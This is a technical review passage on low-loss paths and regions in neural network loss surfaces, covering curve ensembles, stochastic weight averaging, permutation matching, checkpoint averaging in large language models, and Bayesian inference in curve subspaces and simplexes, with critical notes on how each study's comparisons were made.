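The most recent curve ensembles use a language model. Dold, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference*, worked with Qwen2.5-7B, which has about seven billion weights. Storing several full copies would be costly, so they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models. LoRA leaves an original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

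W = W₀ + BA.

Training changes only A and B, which together form an adapter. Each point on the curve is an adapter, and every network along the curve shares the same original weights.

Dold and colleagues join several Bezier curves end to end. Each curve connects two independently fine-tuned adapters, which stay fixed, and has one or more control points that training adjusts. In one long Bezier curve, moving any control point changes the whole shape, whereas joined curves can turn sharply where they meet. With the same number of control points, the joined curves performed as well as or better than one long curve. Training draws a random position for each batch, as in the 2018 method. *Paths and Ambient Spaces in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, found that one position per step was often sufficient.

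The straight lines between adapters had clear loss barriers. Curve segments with one control point lowered the barriers but did not remove them. For the ensemble, Dold and colleagues averaged the predictions at evenly spaced points along the curve, with equal weight. They also tried giving more weight to points that fitted the training data better, but this made the ensemble overconfident and no better than a single network. The curve had already been trained on the same data, so the weighting counted the evidence twice.

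With two control points per piece, the curve ensemble matched or beat a deep ensemble of the same adapters on test log-likelihood across four question-answering datasets. Both ensembles contain the same endpoints, so this comparison isolates what the points in between contribute, though the curve ensemble again needs extra training and more runs per question. There was also little room for any ensemble to improve. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a single adapter was right 88.9% of the time and an ensemble of three 89.7%, each with a margin of about two points. BLoB, a method that represents uncertainty around a single adapter, reached 90.7%.

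Dold and colleagues also trained whole curves from scratch, including the points where the pieces meet. This was faster, and the curves had lower barriers on the training data than curves between fixed adapters. But their test results were less consistent, and they were notably weak on one version of Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a word in a sentence refers to.

On the same dataset, they tried to increase functional diversity directly by adding a loss term that rewards different predictions at two points half the curve's length apart, up to a set limit. The predictions of networks along the curve then differed more, and the test log-likelihood stayed the same or improved.

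## When can the weights along a path be averaged into one network?

Fast geometric ensembling (FGE) saves training time, but its VGG-16 ensemble still runs 22 networks on each image. Averaging the members' weights instead of their predictions leaves a single network to store and run. How well that network performs depends on where the members lie on the loss surface.

### Stochastic weight averaging

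The five researchers who devised FGE also proposed its single-network counterpart, stochastic weight averaging (SWA). Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, start from a network that has had about 75% of its normal training. They continue with a fairly high constant learning rate, or with one that falls from α₁ to α₂ over each cycle of c steps and then jumps straight back:

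α(i) = (1 − t(i))α₁ + t(i)α₂, where t(i) = (mod(i − 1, c) + 1) / c.

FGE's learning rate climbs back gradually. SWA's jumps because the method needs the network to move around more than it needs each saved copy to be accurate. At the end of every cycle, or every epoch if the rate is constant, the current weights w enter a running average of the n networks so far, of which the starting network is the first:

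w_SWA ← (n × w_SWA + w) / (n + 1).

If a weight averages 0.30 over two networks and is 0.60 in the third, its new average is 0.40. The procedure stores one extra copy of the weights, which adds roughly 10% to memory use during training. A network with batch normalisation also needs one extra pass through the training data at the end, as does a network taken from a point on a curve.

The table gives test errors (%) on CIFAR-100. One budget is again the number of epochs used to train a single network, and the last column also gives the number of networks in the FGE ensemble.

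| Network | Ordinary training | SWA, 1 budget | SWA, 1.5 budgets | FGE, 1 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 27.45 | 26.09 | 25.73 | 25.74 (22) |
| ResNet-164 | 21.51 | 20.23 | 19.65 | 20.16 (6) |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 19.18 | 18.54 | 17.85 | 17.73 (12) |

With the same training budget, a single ResNet-164 with averaged weights achieved about 95% of the improvement that FGE got from an ensemble of six networks. The figure was 80% for VGG-16 and only 44% for the Wide ResNet. On CIFAR-10, SWA at one budget beat the FGE ensemble on all three networks, but by only about 0.1 percentage points.

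On ImageNet, Izmailov and colleagues ran SWA for five epochs on a pretrained ResNet-50, which lowered its error from 23.85% to 23.17%. Five epochs of FGE from a nearly identical starting point had produced an ensemble of four networks with an error of 23.31%. Ten epochs of SWA improved three ImageNet classifiers by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points. As with FGE, some of the gain may come from the additional training.

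SWA can also produce a good network from poor ones. Izmailov and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 from scratch with a constant learning rate for 300 epochs. The individual networks stayed at about 65% accuracy because the steps were too large for them to settle, but averaging the weights from epoch 140 onwards gave a network with 81.7% accuracy. Under simplifying assumptions, training with a constant rate draws points from a bell-shaped distribution around the bottom of the basin. In a space with millions of dimensions, nearly all such points lie in a thin shell some distance from the centre, and their average lies closer to the centre.

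Izmailov and colleagues think a central position also explains why SWA does better on new images. For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, the SWA network had a slightly higher training loss than the ordinary network but a test error about 1.5 points lower. The ordinary network was near the edge of a wide flat region, close to a steep rise in loss. Because the test surface is slightly shifted from the training surface, a network near the edge on the training surface may already be on the slope of the test surface. This explanation fits their plots, but researchers dispute how much flatness matters. Izmailov and colleagues cite an argument that no known measure of flatness can by itself explain performance on new data.

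### Why the average resembles an ensemble

Let f(w) be one output of a network for a given image, such as the probability of one class. Let w̄ be the mean of the weights w₁, ..., w_M, and let Δᵢ = wᵢ − w̄ be the displacement of network i from that mean. For small displacements,

f(wᵢ) ≈ f(w̄) + ∇f(w̄) · Δᵢ + ½ Δᵢᵀ H Δᵢ,

where ∇f contains the slopes of f and H its second derivatives, which measure curvature. An ensemble averages the left-hand side over all M networks. The displacements from a mean add up to zero, so the slope terms cancel:

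(1/M) Σ f(wᵢ) − f(w̄) ≈ (1/2M) Σ Δᵢᵀ H Δᵢ.

The predictions of the ensemble and the averaged network therefore differ only by a term of second order in the displacements Δᵢ. The predictions of two members differ by about ∇f(w̄) · (Δᵢ − Δⱼ), which is of first order. If the displacements are around 0.1 in suitable units, the members' predictions can differ by around 0.1 while the averaged network's differ from the ensemble's by only about 0.01, so the members can disagree enough to be useful and still have a good average.

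Izmailov and colleagues checked this on FGE networks. Successive members gave the same answer on at most 87.33% of test images, whereas the averaged network agreed with the ensemble on 95.26%. The difference in predicted probabilities was 0.079 between the averaged network and the ensemble, and 0.126 between successive members. These two values are closer than the algebra might suggest, so real FGE steps are evidently not very small.

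In the two-weight example from the first section, averaging two solutions works less well the farther apart they are. The network predicts x² + y² and the right answer is 1, so it is correct at every point on the unit circle. At the midpoint of two such points a distance d apart, the prediction is 1 − (d/2)². For d = 0.4, the prediction is 0.96 and the loss is 0.0016. For d = 2, the points are on opposite sides of the circle, so the prediction is 0 and the loss is 1.

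Successive ResNet-164 snapshots are nearly six times as far apart as FGE networks, so with the same curvature their second-order term would be about 33 times as large. But the expansion is no longer reliable at such distances, because it uses only the slope and curvature at w̄, and both change between w̄ and each network.

A similar expansion applies to the loss itself. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, use one to explain why averaging works in ByteDance's language models. Rearranged, it gives

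L(w̄) ≈ (1/M) Σ L(wᵢ) − (1/2M) Σ Δᵢᵀ H_L Δᵢ,

where H_L is the curvature of the loss. This has the same form as the identity for ensembles under squared error, with the spread of the weights in place of the spread of the predictions. In a bowl-shaped region the curvature is positive, so the averaged network has a lower loss than its members do on average. On a ridge between two modes the curvature is negative along the line joining them, and averaging raises the loss. Li and colleagues suggest that averaging works best when the members deviate from the optimum in opposing directions. That makes the gain larger, but in a bowl the average beats the mean member even without it. It does not necessarily beat the best member.

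### Training the whole region at once

Small distances make averaging safe, but they also limit how much the members can differ. Wortsman, Horton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Neural Network Subspaces*, avoid this by training an entire line, curve or simplex in a single run. A simplex with two corners is a line and one with three is a triangle. Its m corners ω₁, ..., ω_m start as separate random networks, and each training step does the following:

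1. Draw random shares α₁, ..., α_m that are not negative and add up to 1.
2. Form the network θ = α₁ω₁ + ... + α_mω_m and compute its loss on a batch of examples.
3. Pick two corners at random and add the penalty β cos²(ωⱼ, ωₖ) to the loss.
4. Move every corner downhill. The batch's contribution to the gradient for corner i is αᵢ times the gradient at θ.

The curves in the first section connected two trained networks that stayed fixed. Here training moves the corners too, so the whole simplex moves across the loss surface until the networks in it perform well. Each step processes the batch only once, so the extra computation is small for image classifiers, whose weights take up little memory compared with their intermediate outputs.

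The cosine in the penalty is 0 when two corners are at right angles, as independently trained networks nearly are. Wortsman and colleagues base the penalty on the angle instead of rewarding distance because batch normalisation often lets weights grow or shrink without changing the outputs. For a line of ResNet-50s on ImageNet, the endpoints finished about 127 apart with β = 1 and about 40 apart with no penalty. Two independent networks were about 173 apart. Without the penalty, ensembles from the line were not very accurate.

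The midpoint of a simplex is the plain average of its corners. It can be a good network even though the corners are far apart, because training sampled networks from the space between them. Wortsman and colleagues compared simplex midpoints with SWA on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, averaging as many SWA checkpoints as the simplex had corners. A variant that draws separate mixing proportions for each layer matched or beat SWA in every case. The gain over ordinary training was largest on Tiny ImageNet and for simplexes with more corners.

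With a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, the midpoint also had a lower calibration error than SWA and ordinary training. When Wortsman and colleagues gave some training images random labels, the midpoint was more accurate on clean test images than SWA and than an ordinary network stopped at the best possible moment. The midpoint also did better than ordinary training in similar comparisons on ImageNet, which did not include SWA. The researchers do not report calibration after temperature scaling, so the midpoint's lower calibration error might partly reflect lower overall confidence.

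These gains sometimes require longer training. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 line was slightly less accurate than an ordinary network after 100 epochs, but more accurate when both were trained for 200.

For ensembles, the best networks lie near opposite ends of the line. Two such networks together came close to the accuracy of two independently trained ones, and sometimes matched or exceeded it, with half the training. Six networks drawn at random from a six-cornered simplex were less accurate together than two from opposite ends of a line, so adding more networks from the middle may not help. The layer-by-layer variant had better midpoints but worse ensembles, so a method that improves the averaged network can reduce the diversity an ensemble needs.

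Wortsman and colleagues also tested whether diverse networks must have a barrier between them. They trained a line of Wide ResNet-50s on ImageNet for 300 epochs and took two networks from just beyond its ends. Neither was better than an ordinary network trained for 100 epochs, but together they beat an ensemble of two such networks. Training the line took more epochs than training both ordinary networks, so the result doesn't support using this method in practice. It does show that two networks can share a basin and still differ as usefully as independently trained ones.

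### Reordering hidden units

Two networks from separate ordinary training runs can have very different weights even if they compute the same function. Suppose a network has two hidden ReLU units, the first responding to input x₁ and the second to x₂, and its output is the first minus the second. A second network computes the same function with the units in the opposite order and their outgoing weights swapped to match. The two sets of outgoing weights, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), average to zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. Swapping the second network's units back makes its weights match the first's, so averaging them preserves the function.

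In general, a permutation matrix P reorders the units of layer ℓ without changing the function, provided that the next layer's weights follow:

Wℓ → PWℓ, bℓ → Pbℓ, Wℓ₊₁ → Wℓ₊₁Pᵀ.

A VGG-16 has about 10³⁵¹⁶⁰ such orderings. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most networks found by ordinary training would lie in one basin if their units were in the right order. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives three ways to look for that order. The first pairs units that respond alike to the same training examples, and the second pairs units with similar weights. The third repeatedly adjusts the order to lower the loss at the midpoint, and it works best but is by far the slowest.

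Matching by weights needs no data. It reorders the second network's units to minimise the distance between the two networks' weights. Finding the best order for all layers at once is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method is known. If all layers but one stay fixed, however, the task reduces to pairing the two networks' units in that layer for the highest total similarity, which standard algorithms do quickly. The method goes through the layers in random order and repeats until nothing improves. This took 33 seconds for a ResNet-50.

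After matching, the barrier between separately trained networks vanished on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and for sufficiently wide ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10. A barrier remained between ResNet-20s of standard width. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier between two ResNet-50s by 67%. The merged network was 51.01% accurate, compared with 1.38% for an earlier matching method and about 76% for a normal ResNet-50, so it was not a practical replacement for either original.

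Ainsworth and colleagues report other failures early in training, with VGGs on MNIST, with some unsuitable learning rates, and with ConvNeXt, an image classifier whose design permits few reorderings. They also construct two small networks that classify perfectly but cannot be joined by a barrier-free line under any ordering of their units. One checks the first input in its first layer and the second input in its second layer, and the other does the reverse. Reordering units within a layer cannot align the two networks because it cannot move a computation to a different layer.

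Even a successful merge may not raise accuracy. Ainsworth and colleagues merged five MNIST networks and got a test loss of 0.073, compared with an average of 0.129 for the originals. But the merged network's accuracy was 98.3%, slightly below the 98.5% to 98.7% of the originals. A lower loss with more mistakes suggests that merging mainly made the network less confident, which temperature scaling might also have done. When merging more than two networks, the original procedure aligns each one with the mean of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this mean may itself be a bad network. It proposes merging in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, which takes more computation.

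Later studies extend the approach to the architectures of language models. According to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), permutations do not capture all the ways a transformer's weights can change while its function stays the same. The paper uses a broader set of transformations and finds straight lines with little or no barrier between separately trained image transformers and between GPT-2 models. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) adapts weight matching to models that send each input through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) instead describes networks in which some of each unit's weights are fixed from the start, so that units cannot trade places and separately trained copies can be averaged without matching.

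### Averaging checkpoints of large language models

Weight averaging in large models most often combines networks from a single training run, which avoids the matching problem. The networks are checkpoints, copies of the weights that developers save during pretraining, when a language model learns to predict text. The largest runs use trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words.

Averaging checkpoints has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate, as Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, show with simple algebra. Let θ₀ be the first checkpoint, gᵢ the change subtracted from the weights between checkpoints i − 1 and i, and cⱼ the share of checkpoint j in the average. Then

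Σ cⱼθⱼ = θ₀ − Σ (cᵢ + cᵢ₊₁ + ... + c_k)gᵢ.

Averaging four checkpoints equally scales the three successive changes between them by 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, as if the learning rate had decayed linearly. This is only approximately the same as real decay, because a lower learning rate would have led the model to different weights and therefore different gradients.

The gains from averaging are large when the learning rate is still high. Li and colleagues averaged checkpoints from the constant-rate phase of training ByteDance's models. Scores on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 31.1 to 36.6 for a model with 13 billion weights and from 54.3 to 61.6 for one with 100 billion. NVIDIA trained a 120-billion-weight model on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that averaged models beat the corresponding single checkpoints by 2 to 4 points across twelve benchmarks during the constant-rate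 phase. NVIDIA took the best of three averages each time, which slightly favours averaging.

However, comparing an average with a model whose learning rate has not yet been lowered favors the average, because developers would normally lower the rate before release. Tian, Wang and colleagues made a stricter comparison by taking a 16-billion-weight model after 10.2 trillion tokens and training it on another 400 billion in two ways, once with a falling rate and once with a constant rate followed by averaging. The averaged model scored 63.95 across the benchmarks and the falling-rate model 62.67, and a gap of about 1.2 points remained after both had been fine-tuned. Averaging checkpoints from a run with a falling rate gave no improvement. The averaged model's loss at predicting text was slightly higher, 0.697 against 0.675, so it was better only when judged by the benchmarks.

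Other comparisons are less favourable. In ByteDance's version, averaging merely matched a falling learning rate by the end. In NVIDIA's main run, the advantage of averaging nearly disappeared as the rate fell over the last 5 trillion tokens. In tests on a smaller model, averaging beat a falling rate over about 500 billion tokens but not over 1 trillion or more. Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, tested averaging on seven smaller tasks, including translation, speech recognition and medical imaging. Averaging reached a preset score with about 15% less computing time, but it improved final scores only slightly and could not fully replace a falling rate. The best averaging window covered about 1% of the training run.

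Even when averaging improves the final model only slightly, it shows how good the model would be if training stopped now. Without it, developers have to start a separate run with a falling learning rate to find out. NVIDIA estimates that averaging instead could save about 4 trillion tokens of training, or 16% of the whole run. When a small model's training collapsed, Li and colleagues averaged three checkpoints from before the collapse and resumed from there, and the model got past the point of failure.

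Developers differ on whether to release an averaged model. The Ling 2.0 family, which goes up to a trillion weights, uses averaging instead of a falling learning rate, according to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025). NVIDIA's final base model was an average of checkpoints spanning 500 billion tokens, even though the learning rate had already fallen. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a base model averaged from its last six checkpoints, which its developers found consistently better than any one of them. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that a series of averages of late checkpoints gave no decisive gain, and its developers kept a single checkpoint.

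How developers weight the checkpoints seems to matter less than which ones they include. In Li and colleagues' tests, the differences between plain and recency-weighted averages faded as training went on, and *Extra-Merge* (2026) uses the plain average as its standard baseline. Tian, Wang and colleagues found, however, that an exponentially weighted average, which favours recent checkpoints most strongly, scored about a point lower than a plain one. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), a plain average of the last four checkpoints is the default, and TIES, a more elaborate method that discards small and conflicting weight changes before merging, did worse than the final checkpoint alone. Averages that reach back too far also fail. Early in one ByteDance run, when the weights were still changing quickly, averaging checkpoints 16 billion or more tokens apart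 gave a worse model than no averaging.

Developers can also average separate runs if the runs share enough of their training, as Frankle and colleagues' results suggest. Wortsman and colleagues obtained accurate averages of five image classifiers that trained separately after a shared start. For its OLMo 2 language models, the Allen Institute for AI repeated the last stage of training three times from the same starting point, with the data in different orders, and averaged the results. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that on six data mixtures, the average was at least as good as the best single run. The released 7-billion-weight model is an average of three such runs, and the 13- and 32-billion-weight models are averages of four.

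## Do larger low-loss regions give better uncertainty estimates?

An ordinary ensemble gives all its members equal weight. Bayesian model averaging weights each network's prediction by how well that network explains the training data, and in principle it covers every possible setting of the weights. On an input unlike the training data, networks that fit the training data equally well may disagree, and averaging them gives a suitably cautious prediction. If w stands for the weights, D for the training data and y for the answer to a new input x, the average is

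p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

The first factor in the integral is one network's prediction. The second factor, the posterior, determines how much that prediction counts in the average, and it is proportional to p(D | w) × p(w). The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct training answers. The prior p(w) is how plausible the weights are before we see any data, and it is usually higher for small weights.

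Researchers can't compute this integral over millions of dimensions, so they draw networks at random in proportion to the posterior and take the plain average of their predictions. Networks with a larger share of the posterior turn up more often, so no further weighting is necessary. Drawing good networks is hard because almost every point in weight space is a useless network. A mode-connecting curve helps by marking out a small region with many good networks, where sampling is practical.

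### Sampling in the plane of a curve

Izmailov, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Subspace Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning*, let the weights vary in only a few directions:

w = ŵ + z₁v₁ + ... + z_K v_K.

The point ŵ and the directions v₁, ..., v_K stay fixed, so sampling varies only the K numbers z. For a curve subspace, K is 2. The point ŵ is the midpoint of the straight line between the curve's endpoints, v₁ points from ŵ to one endpoint, and v₂ points from ŵ to the midpoint of the curve. The bend θ and the whole curve lie in the plane through ŵ spanned by v₁ and v₂.

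In the two-weight example from the first section, ŵ is the centre of the circle and the good networks form a thin ring around it. A bell-shaped distribution centred on ŵ would favour networks near the centre over the good ones on the ring. Izmailov and colleagues had this problem with a real curve, where two methods that fit a formula to the posterior gave poor results. Elliptical slice sampling worked better. It draws a random point from the prior, forms an ellipse through that point and the current one, and tries points on the ellipse until the likelihood of one exceeds a random threshold. This needs no gradients, but each point tried requires a pass through the training data.

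The posterior also needs an adjustment. For a classifier, the likelihood is e^(−nL), where n is the number of training examples and L the average loss. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR, a network whose loss is lower by just 0.001 has a likelihood e⁵⁰ times as high, or about 5 × 10²¹. In the full weight space, the enormous number of slightly worse networks can offset this. A plane has too few of them, so nearly all the weight falls on the best-fitting network and its closest neighbours. Izmailov and colleagues therefore use a tempered posterior:

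p_T(z | D) ∝ p(D | z)^(1/T) p(z).

This temperature determines which networks enter the average, whereas temperature scaling softens the predictions. At T = 1 the posterior is unchanged, and as T grows it approaches the prior. The researchers used cross-validation to choose a T of 10,000 for curve subspaces and 5,000 for simpler ones. At 10,000, the 50,000 images have the weight of five. A difference of 0.001 in loss then changes a network's weight by only 0.5%, but a perfect network still gets 10¹⁰ times the weight of one that guesses among 100 classes. The result is close to an even average over the low-loss region. In a test on CIFAR-100, a T near 1 gave no improvement over ordinary training, and values between 1,000 and 10,000 worked well.

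### What the plane adds

The curve plane showed its clearest advantage on an artificial regression problem, in which a network had to learn a function from 400 noisy points in three separate intervals. A good model should become less certain outside those intervals. Uncertainty hardly grew away from the data with ten random directions, but it did grow with the first ten principal components, the directions along which the weights had moved most during training. It adapted best with the curve plane, even though the plane has only two dimensions. However, this comparison relies on looking at plots, and Izmailov and colleagues used only principal components in their standard regression benchmarks, so those results don't test curves.

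On CIFAR-100, they compared the subspaces with stochastic weight averaging (SWA) and its extension SWAG, which Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. SWAG centres a bell-shaped distribution on the SWA network. It uses the weights that training passes through to estimate the distribution's spread, including along a few directions in which many weights move together. It then draws networks from this distribution and averages their predictions. The results below are for ResNet-164.

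| Method | Accuracy (%) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| One SWA network | 80.19 | 0.737 |
| The same network with temperature scaling | 80.19 | 0.677 |
| SWAG | 79.90 | 0.708 |
| Random directions | 80.17 | 0.686 |
| Principal components | 80.54 | 0.665 |
| Curve plane | 81.55 | 0.649 |

The curve plane did best on both measures, but temperature scaling alone achieved about two thirds of the curve plane's improvement in likelihood over the SWA network. The ranking of the simpler subspaces is uncertain because an appendix gives a likelihood of 0.686 for principal components, the same as for random directions in the main results.

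The gain in accuracy is harder to attribute to the sampling. Building the plane takes about three times as much training as a single network, since it requires two endpoints and a curve. In Garipov and colleagues' experiments, an ensemble of three independently trained ResNet-164s reached 81.4% accuracy, almost the same as the curve plane's 81.55% ± 0.26. The training procedures differed, and the plane had the advantage of starting from SWA networks. Izmailov and colleagues did not test the plane against an ensemble of its own endpoints. They used principal components for their remaining experiments because finding them takes much less computation. For a network with 36 million weights, finding them took four minutes on a laptop, while training the network took eight hours on a GPU.

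### Do more dimensions help?

Two dimensions seem to be too few to capture all the uncertainty. Dold, Rügamer and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Semi-structured Subspace Inference*, studied models that add a neural network to an ordinary linear formula:

μ = xᵀβ + network(u).

Here μ is the predicted mean and β holds the coefficients that a user wants to interpret, such as the effect of a patient's age. The network handles complicated inputs such as images. The researchers train β and all k + 1 control points of a Bezier curve together. They then sample the network's weights in the k-dimensional space that the control points span, and sample β without restriction.

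The test networks were small enough to sample all their weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a thorough but slow method. On a problem with 337 network weights, a two-dimensional subspace gave overconfident predictions, both near the data and away from it. With 12 dimensions, the uncertainty was almost the same as from full sampling. The mean log-likelihood on test data (higher is better) was 1.14 with two dimensions, 1.27 with 12 and 1.26 with full sampling. In 50 simulated datasets, the estimates of β were right on average whatever the dimension, but small subspaces gave intervals that were too narrow. With 12 or 16 dimensions, the intervals contained the true value about as often as those from full sampling.

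Dold and colleagues also tried two and five dimensions on eight regression datasets. Five dimensions helped a lot on some datasets but didn't help on others. On a diabetes dataset, they raised the log-likelihood from −2.40 to −1.21, close to the −1.18 from full sampling. On airfoil noise, the subspace stayed far behind full sampling, at −0.19 against 0.92. On a dataset of 33,058 skin-lesion records, a two-dimensional subspace separated malignant from benign cases better than a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around one trained network. The areas under the ROC curve were 0.841 and 0.795, where 1 is perfect. That test did not include a deep ensemble.

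A flat subspace contains a lot of bad networks besides the good ones near the curve. *Paths and Ambient Spaces in Neural Loss Landscapes*, by several of the same researchers, therefore describes sampling in a "tunnel" around the path:

w = φ(t) + ξ₁κ₁(t) + ... + ξ_(K−1) κ_(K−1)(t).

The coordinate t measures position along the path, and each ξ measures displacement in a direction κ perpendicular to it. In the circle example, t runs around the ring and ξ across it, so the ring becomes a straight strip that a sampler can follow easily. The prior is uniform in distance along the path and falls off to the sides. A prior uniform in t would favour parts of the path where the weights change slowly. On artificial data, the tunnel and the flat subspace predicted about equally well, but sampling in the tunnel produced more independent samples, especially with many dimensions.

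The paper also compares methods on five regression datasets, using networks with fewer than a thousand weights. The table gives the mean log-likelihood on test data.

| Data | Deep ensemble | Curve plane | Tunnel, 2 dimensions | Tunnel, 20 dimensions | Full sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | −1.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Bike sharing | −0.94 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Concrete | −0.94 | −0.29 | −0.08 | −0.04 | 0.09 |
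| Energy | −0.91 | 1.59 | 1.74 | 1.70 | 2.18 |
| Yacht | −0.91 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 2.90 |

Going from 2 to 20 dimensions usually helped a little, but full sampling was still better in every case. The change from plane to tunnel is harder to interpret because several things changed at once. The plane was built from a curve with two fixed endpoints, while the tunnel was built from a curve whose points were all free to move. The two methods also used different samplers.

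The deep ensemble's scores look like an artefact. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 has a log density of −½ ln(2π), or −0.92, at its peak, and four of the five scores are within 0.03 of that value. The researchers had rescaled the data to a standard deviation of 1, so they seem to have scored the ensemble as if its predictions were very uncertain, although its typical errors were only 0.07 to 0.31. The ensemble scores in the 2024 study are similarly uniform, between −1.99 and −2.20 on all eight datasets. Comparing typical errors avoids this problem and still favours the 20-dimensional tunnel on every dataset, for example with errors of 0.18 against 0.30 on airfoil noise and 0.28 against 0.31 on concrete.

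Better likelihood doesn't always come with better accuracy. On MNIST, widening the tunnel from 2 to 20 dimensions improved the likelihood but not necessarily the accuracy, because samples from a wider tunnel lie farther from the well-performing path. The tunnel also had a much better likelihood than a Laplace approximation but was no more accurate. Larger subspaces also need more memory, since a k-dimensional subspace requires k + 1 full sets of weights.

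### Growing simplexes of low loss

In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (2021), Benton, Maddox and colleagues looked for volumes of low loss for larger image classifiers. As a first test, they fitted SWAG to the bend of a curve instead of to a network. Every bend they sampled gave another low-loss path between the same two endpoints, so the original path is one of many in a wider region.

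Their main method, SPRO (Simplicial Pointwise Random Optimization), builds simplexes one corner at a time. Unlike Wortsman and colleagues' method, which trains all corners together, SPRO begins with networks that have already finished training. It adds each new corner as follows:

1. Place the new corner at the average of the existing ones.
2. Draw five networks at random from the simplex and average their loss on a batch of examples.
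3. Subtract a small multiple of the logarithm of the simplex's volume.
4. Move only the new corner downhill, and repeat from step 2 until it has finished training.

The quantity to minimise is

(1/H) Σ L(φₕ) − λ log V,

where φ₁ to φ_H are the sampled networks, H is 5 and V is the volume, which follows from the distances between corners. The new corner starts inside the region that the others already span, where it adds no volume. The loss there is low, so without the second term nothing would push the corner outwards. A very small λ, based on a value of 10⁻⁸, is enough, and changing it hardly affected test accuracy.

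Benton and colleagues used the method to measure how many dimensions a connecting region has. They took two VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and kept adding corners that both networks shared. The region's volume peaked at about 10⁵ and fell to about 10⁻⁴ with the eleventh corner, so that corner added almost no new direction. They drew 25 networks from each region, and all of them classified more than 98% of the training images correctly. The low-loss region therefore has at least 10 dimensions.

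They also joined seven networks through nine shared corners and concluded that all modes found by ordinary training lie in one connected volume. Their experiments don't establish this, because they cover only a few networks of a few types. Tian and colleagues connected modes in several newer architectures and still call a single connected region a plausible hypothesis.

Benton and colleagues averaged networks drawn from simplexes that join several modes, but the resulting ensembles were only somewhat better than the baselines. The best ensembles generally had the fewest modes and connecting corners.

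### Ensembles from separate simplexes

ESPRO, the version recommended for ensembles, grows a separate simplex from each independently trained network instead of connecting the modes. It then averages the predictions of networks drawn from all the simplexes.

On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ensemble of three VGG-16 networks had an error of about 6.2%. ESPRO, which extends each network to a triangle by adding two corners, reduced the error to about 5.7%, or about 50 fewer mistakes in 10,000 images. Each network took 200 epochs to train and each new corner took 10, so the six corners added 60 epochs to the original 600. But these epochs take more computation than ordinary ones, because each step evaluates five networks. Measured training time is a better basis for comparison, and ESPRO does better for nearly any given amount of it on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

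Running the ensemble takes much more computation than running an ordinary one. Benton and colleagues chose 25 samples because adding more hardly lowered the error. This is the total for the ensemble according to the main text but the number per simplex according to the appendix, so three triangles require either 25 or 75 runs per image, compared with three for the ordinary ensemble. If the networks use batch normalisation, each sampled network also needs 100 batches of training data to update its statistics.

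The comparison leaves out fast geometric ensembling, which reached 5.66% error from three starts with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 in Garipov and colleagues' experiments. However, three independent networks also did better in those experiments (5.90%) than in this comparison. ESPRO also helped little with an image transformer on CIFAR-100, where its error was slightly lower than a deep ensemble's but its negative log-likelihood was slightly worse. Training was unstable and the simplex had a volume of only about 10⁻²¹, so its networks were too similar to one another.

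### The test on corrupted images

The claim that low-loss regions help when the data shift rests on CIFAR-10 images with artificial damage of increasing severity, a standard test for uncertainty methods. Besides deep ensembles, Benton and colleagues compared ESPRO with MultiSWAG, which gives each member of a deep ensemble its own SWAG distribution. *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) writes the result as an equal mixture of K bell curves:

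q(w | D) = (1/K) Σ N(w; ŵₖ, Σ̂ₖ),

where ŵₖ and Σ̂ₖ are the centre and spread around network k. The comparison also included MultiSWA, an ensemble with one weight-averaged network per member.

The main text gives results for one corruption. ESPRO had the highest accuracy and the best likelihood at every severity. All the methods had been strongly overconfident, so the researchers applied temperature scaling to each before comparing likelihoods. ESPRO's likelihood advantage therefore doesn't come simply from softer predictions.

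This corruption is described as Gaussian noise in the text but as Gaussian blur in the caption. The caption is probably right, because the appendix covers 18 corruptions, including Gaussian blur and three other kinds of noise, but not Gaussian noise. The corruptions range from fog and snow to JPEG compression, and the appendix plots accuracy, likelihood and calibration error for each. It doesn't give averages or count how often each method came first, so the main text's claim that ESPRO "generally performs the best" is hard to quantify. All of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10.

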